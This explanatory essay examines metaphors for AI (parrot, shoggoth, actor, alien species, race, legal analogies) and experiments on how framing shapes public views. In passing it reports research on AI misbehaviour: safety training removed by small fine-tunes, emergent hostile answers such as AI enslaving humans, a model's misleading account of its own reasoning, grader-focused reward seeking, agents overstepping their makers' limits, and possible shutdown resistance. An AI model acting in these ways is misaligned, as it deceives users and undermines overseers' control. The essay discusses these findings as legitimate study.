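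To turn a language model into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. More recently, companies have added long runs of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

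### The parrot

The parrot metaphor developed from an earlier thought experiment about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and joined by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that the catapult sounds like a great idea. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

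In this story the octopus is the model, the messages are its training text, and the islands are the world the text describes. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and two co-authors, 2021) gave the idea its famous name. A parrot repeats sounds it has heard without meaning anything by them, and "stochastic" means that the model combines phrases by probability.

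Calling a language model a parrot implies two claims. The first is that the model has no intention to communicate, so any meaning in its output comes from the reader. The second, which Bender and Gebru made in writing, is that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form".

Philosophers and linguists still dispute the claim about meaning. It applies less clearly to current models than to the octopus, because many are also trained on images, and agents can run a program and read the result. But even someone who fully accepts the claim learns very little from it about what a model can do.

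The evidence has gone against the claim about ability. Under the octopus test, a model should converse fluently but fail on unfamiliar practical problems. Bender and Koller got useless replies when they put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's model at the time, but current models give sensible advice. Stronger evidence came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. No model could have repeated a proof from its training text, because nobody had found one. The result concerns the *permanent* of a matrix, which for a two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* + *bc*. The more familiar determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large matrices. The proofs show that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that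 grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Someone defending the parrot metaphor can correctly reply that a formal proof is only the manipulation of form, and that Lean checks it without understanding it. This makes the 2021 sentence defensible but much less reassuring, because if manipulating form is enough to settle a famous open problem, it may also be enough to find a flaw in a bank's software.

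Bender has held to her view. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that testers may be mistakenly seeing "reasoning" in a system that only models which words follow which, and she points out that companies infer general abilities from a limited number of tests. That is a fair warning about benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to a proof of a new theorem. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that correct output is "just by chance" and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. Luck cannot explain a long proof in which one wrong step would ruin the result. Perhaps she meant that nothing in the training aims at truth, which is roughly right for a base model, since it learns to predict false sentences as well as true ones. But when developers reward a model only for answers that pass a check, the training does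 aim at correct answers, at least on those tasks.

"Parrot" therefore fails the glosslighting check in the opposite direction from "reasoning". In the narrow sense, calling a model a parrot means that it doesn't mean anything by its words, but in the ordinary sense it suggests that the model can only repeat. A model that can do more than repeat can still cause the harms that worried Bender and Gebru, such as absorbing prejudice from web text and producing fluent nonsense that readers trust.

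### The shoggoth and other aliens

The alien metaphor starts from surprise at what models can do. Mitchell's 2024 column opens by quoting the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to people in an eerily human way. The best-known alien is the shoggoth, a shapeless, eye-covered monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. On 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two shoggoths. One was labelled "GPT-3", and the other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", held a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

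The shoggoth stands for the base model and its mask for RLHF, so a user who chats with the assistant sees the mask. *What's With the Shoggoths?* (Lambert) recounts that later versions of the drawing added a human face to represent training on sample conversations. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) quotes @TetraspaceWest, who told *The New York Times* that the shoggoth stands for something that thinks in a way "totally different from the way that humans think" and need not be evil or sentient. But Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants who rebelled against their makers, and readers who know the story may well expect the same of language models.

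Two predictions that follow from the drawing hold up fairly well. One is that RLHF changes a model's surface more than what lies beneath it, so the mask should slip easily. In early 2023, a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and alive. Later that year, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

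The other prediction is that a model can produce human answers by inhuman methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and the model combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. This explanation, learned from human text, did not match the method the model had learned through practice at prediction.

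None of this shows that the monster wants anything. In March 2023 Robert_AIZI, a writer on the forum LessWrong, asked whether there is any "real identity" under the mask, or whether a model "could just be a pile of masks". Branwen replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be doing the acting. Both can be right, because one network can produce every character a model plays without having a motive of its own, just as a games console runs a game's heroes and villains without sharing their goals. But training changes the network, whereas playing a game does not change the console, so the network could acquire tendencies that persist from one character to the next.

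In *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) accept the comparison of language models to a monster but argue that the monster is not new, because the models have "much older cousins in markets and bureaucracies". Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, explains this in *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth. A market reduces what millions of people know and want to prices, a state reduces its citizens to records, and a model reduces the written web to something people can query. Following the psychologist Alison Gopnik, he calls models *cultural technologies*, closer to library catalogues than to individual minds.

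On this view, people should ask what the summary leaves out and who controls it, as they would with a census or a credit score. These are good questions, and asking them doesn't require assuming that the model has a hidden self. Markets and bureaucracies can do great harm that nobody in them intends, so the comparison is less comforting than it may sound. It also fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits an agent. Markets and states run on human beings, as Shalizi notes, so they depend on people continuing to take part, whereas an agent can keep working while its users are asleep.

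In a 2024 TED talk, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed thinking of AI as a "new digital species", a biological version of the alien metaphor. A species reproduces, inherits traits and competes for what it needs to live, so the phrase suggests that AI will try to preserve itself. AI models do undergo selection, because companies copy the ones that sell and build new ones on what worked in the old. But since companies do the selecting, the process is more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild. Breeding can still produce unintended traits, and a model could come to resist being switched off because staying on helps it finish tasks. That prediction needs evidence beyond the species metaphor.

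Yudkowsky and Soares make the narrower claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI companies grow their systems instead of crafting them. This is close to literally true. Engineers write the program that adjusts the parameters, but nobody chooses the billions of resulting values or can tell from them what the model will do, so an engineer who finds an unwanted behaviour usually can't look up the line of code that causes it. But "grown" hides how much the developers decide. They choose the text, the rewards and when to stop, and unlike parents, they can repeat a run with one ingredient changed. Some extensions of the metaphor go beyond the evidence. Many Minds (2026), a podcast on which Mitchell discussed AI metaphors, mentions talk of AI entering its "adolescence", a word that implies AI will reach adulthood given time.

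### The actor

In September 2022, before ChatGPT and the drawing, the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed a different account in the essay *Simulators*. Janus argued that a base model is a simulator rather than an agent or a genie, because it will continue a speech by a saint as readily as one by a murderer. The characters in its output are *simulacra*, which the model produces without being any of them. RLHF then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default.

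Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds turned this into a more familiar metaphor in *Role play with large language models* (2023). The model corresponds to an actor, the assistant to a part, and the conversation so far to a script that the actor continues by improvising. Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. When a chatbot plays and the user finally asks for the answer, it names an object that fits its earlier replies, but if the user regenerates that last message, it may name a different one that fits equally well. It had never settled on an object. (A newer model that writes out its reasoning first could note one down, so the example is less telling than it was.)

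Shanahan and colleagues point out that a system playing a character who fears for its survival might do what such a character would do, and that if it can send emails or move money, the harm to its victims would be the same whether or not the fear was real. Thinking of the model as an actor does change predictions about its behaviour. If a model infers from its training what sort of character it is playing, a small amount of training on one kind of behaviour could change how it behaves everywhere.

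In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws into code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

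If a language model were like a parrot, training it on bad code should make it produce more bad code and otherwise talk as before. The shoggoth explains the hostile answers better, since someone could say that the training tore off the mask. But two comparisons count against that explanation. When the researchers kept the flawed code and changed only the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the hostile answers almost disappeared. Someone who supplies flawed code for a class is acting as a teacher rather than a saboteur who slips it in secretly. And when the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests, which should also remove the mask, it complied more often but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions.

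In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns. In ordinary text, one of these patterns was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the assistant's usual behaviour. An actor can return to an earlier part, so the actor metaphor fits this recovery better than the shoggoth metaphor, in which nothing suggests that the mask would go back on as easily as it came off.

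Research on open models suggests that the assistant is itself a role built from older ones. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The same dimension already existed in base models, where it was associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Models tended to drift away from the assistant role in long conversations about a user's emotions or the model's own nature, and some then adopted other identities. When the researchers kept activity along this dimension within its normal range, the models gave fewer harmful answers.

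For chatbots that learned mainly from human text, then, the actor is the best supported metaphor. It still has a misleading entailment. Human actors have lives and opinions apart from their roles, so the metaphor brings back the hidden self it was supposed to replace. It may also fit less well as training changes. The characters a model plays come from human writing, but long reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, whether or not any human character would do it. Lambert remarks that the shoggoth now has less to do with RLHF than with how little anyone understands the models, especially those shaped by the latest reinforcement learning.

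o3's growing focus on the grader could be an early case of a tendency that belongs to the network rather than to any one character it plays. But the pupil who cares only about the exam is also a familiar human character, so o3 could instead be like an actor who has settled into that role. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by having one model play many characters, including some who despise exams, and checking whether all of them still favor what the grader rewards.

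## Does the choice of metaphor change what people and governments think about AI risk?

Specialists use the shoggoth and the actor as metaphors, but most people describe AI in more ordinary terms. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 types. Tools and brains each made up 10%, search engines 9%, and assistants and robots 8% each. Genies and other magical figures made up 4%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. Aliens, actors and races are not among the 20 types.

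Most people who compared AI to a genie pictured a friendly one. They chose the metaphor because a genie can do almost anything, but that same power worried Wiener and Yudkowsky. We therefore can't tell which entailments people have in mind just by counting their metaphors.

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to measure how human-like the metaphors were, by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit each answer better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. A similar score for warmth rose by 41%, while the score for competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The products were changing in the same months, so the metaphors may have changed because the products did.

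People who used warmer metaphors for AI also trusted it more. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 types of metaphor raised this to 15%, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. But this is a correlation, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish what causes it. Someone who already trusts AI may call it a friend for that reason, and a good experience with a chatbot could produce both the trust and the metaphor.

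*Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, published in 2018 by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, observed that English-language stories usually give AI a human-like body and tend towards extreme hopes or fears. It warned that such stories could create false expectations and draw public debate away from more pressing problems. This is plausible, but a survey of stories can't show how much the stories change people's opinions.

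### Experiments on wording

The most direct test so far is a 2026 experiment with 815 Americans. Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. In each pair, one group's text used anthropomorphic language (wording that attributes human abilities or mental states to something nonhuman) and the other's did not. A fifth group read about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered the same questions before and after reading, including who is responsible for what AI does, whether people could lose control of it, whether it could replace doctors and teachers, whether anyone can test it for safety, and whether it is good for society.

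The researchers analysed the answers with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is no effect).

A value far above 1 supports an effect, and a value far below 1 supports the absence of one. An ordinary significance test cannot provide support for the absence of an effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic language on every outcome except the competence of AI compared with teachers, where it was inconclusive. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that outcome.

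The text about dangers did change some answers. Readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and became less confident that anyone can test AI for safety (about 37). These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The evidence favoured no change in views about job losses or the responsibility of users and developers, and it was inconclusive on loss of control, the question closest to the arguments about takeover. This part of the experiment was weaker because it compared the same people before and after reading, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers expected. Still, a single reading session evidently changed some opinions, while human-like wording had little or no effect in the same time. The experiment could not rule out very small effects, or effects that build up over years of headlines.

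Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found a clearer effect. They divided 470 Americans into four groups. Three groups each watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of training, and differed in one section. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among those who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned.

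Even so, few people came to believe that a chatbot has feelings. The average rating for emotional capacities was 2.15 after the companion video, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. The companion video didn't make people trust a model's answers more either. Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77), compared with 4.31 after the companion video. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, however, human-like metaphors went with more trust. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people, and the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. In the repeat, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to accept self-contradictory answers.

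The two experiments are compatible because they differed in what they changed and what they measured. The first changed the wording of a text and kept its content, while part of the companion video was an argument for a particular idea of what a language model is. On political topics, too, Brugman and colleagues found larger effects for whole messages built on a metaphorical idea than for metaphorical words. Chen and colleagues also asked mainly about minds, whereas the questions in the wording experiment were mainly about responsibility, jobs and society. Someone can decide that a chatbot has intentions of a sort without changing their view on safety tests.

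Other experiments suggest that the effect of human-like language depends on the setting. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 Germans an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale when the article stressed risks, but not when it stressed progress. Describing it as warm and empathetic had a smaller and less reliable effect. In a second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot that was either "Kai", with a human portrait and a friendly manner, or "InfoBot", with a picture of a chip. People felt more connected to Kai but did not trust it more.

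Warmth itself does seem to affect trust. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), 400 Americans played a trust game, in which players gain by relying on a partner who proves reliable. Players trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partner seemed cold. This is causal evidence about the partner's character rather than the metaphor. None of these experiments found that changing the metaphor alone altered people's estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control.

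### Messages that calm and messages that alarm

Campaigners want a message that works, and they care less than psychologists do about which part of it has the effect. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises advocates on communication, recommends describing AI as an "echo" of the biases in its training data and an "amplifier" that spreads those biases further. In both metaphors, society is the source of the sound. They entail that the fault lies in unequal institutions rather than in a prejudiced programmer, and that the remedy is to change the source or turn down the volume. Neither metaphor covers behaviour that nobody put into the system, such as agents overstepping limits their makers had set.

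FrameWorks Institute researchers tested their messages on 8,255 people, nearly all of them in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. People who read the message that used the amplifier metaphor were less likely to believe that AI is always objective. But the comparison group read no message, and the amplifier message also stated directly that biased data lead to biased results. That information alone may have caused the difference.

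The institute also recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured when they heard this. FrameWorks counts that as a success because it wants people to think about present injustice instead. The evidence for this effect is much weaker than the total of 8,255 suggests, since the focus groups had 36 members and each round of interviews had 50.

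The reassurance is also poorly founded, because Russell's argument about wrong objectives applies whether or not the system is conscious. A definition can calm people's fears without answering the argument behind them. In a later toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), FrameWorks tells advocates to avoid metaphors in which AI "thinks" or "decides", and not to open by presenting AI as an unstoppable force. This is good advice for a campaign about biased welfare software, but a campaigner who followed it could not describe what OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face.

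MIRI wants the opposite reaction. In its 2024 communications strategy, it said that it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and that it would state its views bluntly instead of softening them to seem respectable. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is similarly blunt. Both organisations speak from their own frame, as Lakoff advised, whether or not they had him in mind.

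FrameWorks assumes that fear of takeover crowds out concern about present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Campaigners against present harms therefore have less reason to calm fears of catastrophe than FrameWorks supposes. But participants remained more worried about present harms throughout, so a campaign only about extinction focuses on the risk that concerns its audience less.

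### The race

The race is the metaphor that governments use most openly. In July 2025 the White House called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. A race has a finish line, one winner and a fixed direction. The metaphor implies that speed is a virtue and that anyone who slows down for safety work loses. Some of these entailments fit AI badly. There is no agreed finish line, several countries can benefit from the same technology, and a company gains nothing by building a system first if that system escapes control.

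Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman stated the danger without the metaphor in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, precautions slow a team down, the fastest team builds the AI, and everyone gets nothing if it causes a disaster. Suppose two equally capable companies each take precautions that give an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and each values its rival's safe success at half its own. With an even chance of finishing first, each can expect

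0.8 × (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 0.6.

If one company cuts its precautions slightly, so that the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80% to 79%, it is sure to finish first, and its expected value is 0.79. Its rival then has the same reason to cut a little further, and this continues until neither takes any precautions. But if each company values the other's safe success as highly as its own, being careful has an expected value of 0.8 and cutting precautions only 0.79, so neither has a reason to cut them.

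The outcome therefore depends on how much each side minds losing, which language might change. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages governments to distrust one another, hurry and neglect safety. A real race would make these dangers worse and could lead to conflict, and a clear victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project instead.

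The United States and China are rivals in AI, and a different metaphor would not change that. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. But rivals are not necessarily in a race. They can compete for decades without a finish line, and they can agree to avoid what would ruin both, as Washington and Moscow did in their arms-control treaties. Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits on AI also depends on competitors being able to slow down together.

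Americans do not seem to accept the whole metaphor either. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 9% preferred speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that answer. In a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, Americans on average weakly agreed both that their country should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Neither survey shows how the word "race" affects opinion, because neither compared it with another word while holding the facts fixed.

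A metaphor's influence on governments is even harder to establish, because researchers can't randomly assign metaphors to governments. An official who already wants fewer rules has a good reason to talk about an AI race, so the policy preference may lead to the choice of metaphor.

### Analogies in law

Courts at least leave a record of their reasoning, and comparing new things with old ones is part of a judge's job. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2016), the legal scholar Ryan Calo gives the example of email. If courts treat an email like a sealed letter, the police need more justification to read it than if courts treat it like a postcard. Calo mainly discusses the reverse case, in which judges compare people to robots to mean that they followed instructions and had no discretion. He warned that this picture would mislead courts as real robots became less predictable.

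Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, and warned policymakers against adopting one without examining what it implies for regulation. Some metaphors are easy to miss. Brookings, in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, notes that legislators have written of tools that "make" consequential decisions, which could suggest that nobody else made them. But the wording need not have that effect. Colorado's 2024 AI law described systems that make such decisions, but it placed the legal duties on the companies that develop and use them.

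In copyright cases, the main dispute is often over what to compare the model to. In January 2023 three artists sued Stability AI and other companies, and in their complaint they called the image generator Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool". A collage contains pieces of other pictures, so the metaphor implies that every output contains copies. Defenders of the companies prefer to compare the model to an art student, who may look at any number of paintings without paying each painter.

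Neither comparison is accurate. Stable Diffusion is a file of a few gigabytes trained on more than two billion images, so it has room for only a byte or two per image and cannot store them all. But *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found about a hundred training images that the program could reproduce almost exactly, after searching among the 350,000 that appeared most often in the data. In October 2023 the judge, William Orrick, dismissed most of the claims and, rather than settle the case by choosing a metaphor, told the artists to explain whether they meant that the program contains compressed copies. He allowed revised copyright claims to proceed the following August.

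Two other judges in the same California district disagreed about the student comparison in June 2025. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, wrote that the authors' objection to competition from AI was like an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching a child to write does not create a product that anyone can use to generate countless competing books. Both judges still found the training in their cases to be fair use, Chhabria because the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He indicated that authors who brought such evidence would often win, though it would not have helped them under Alsup's comparison.
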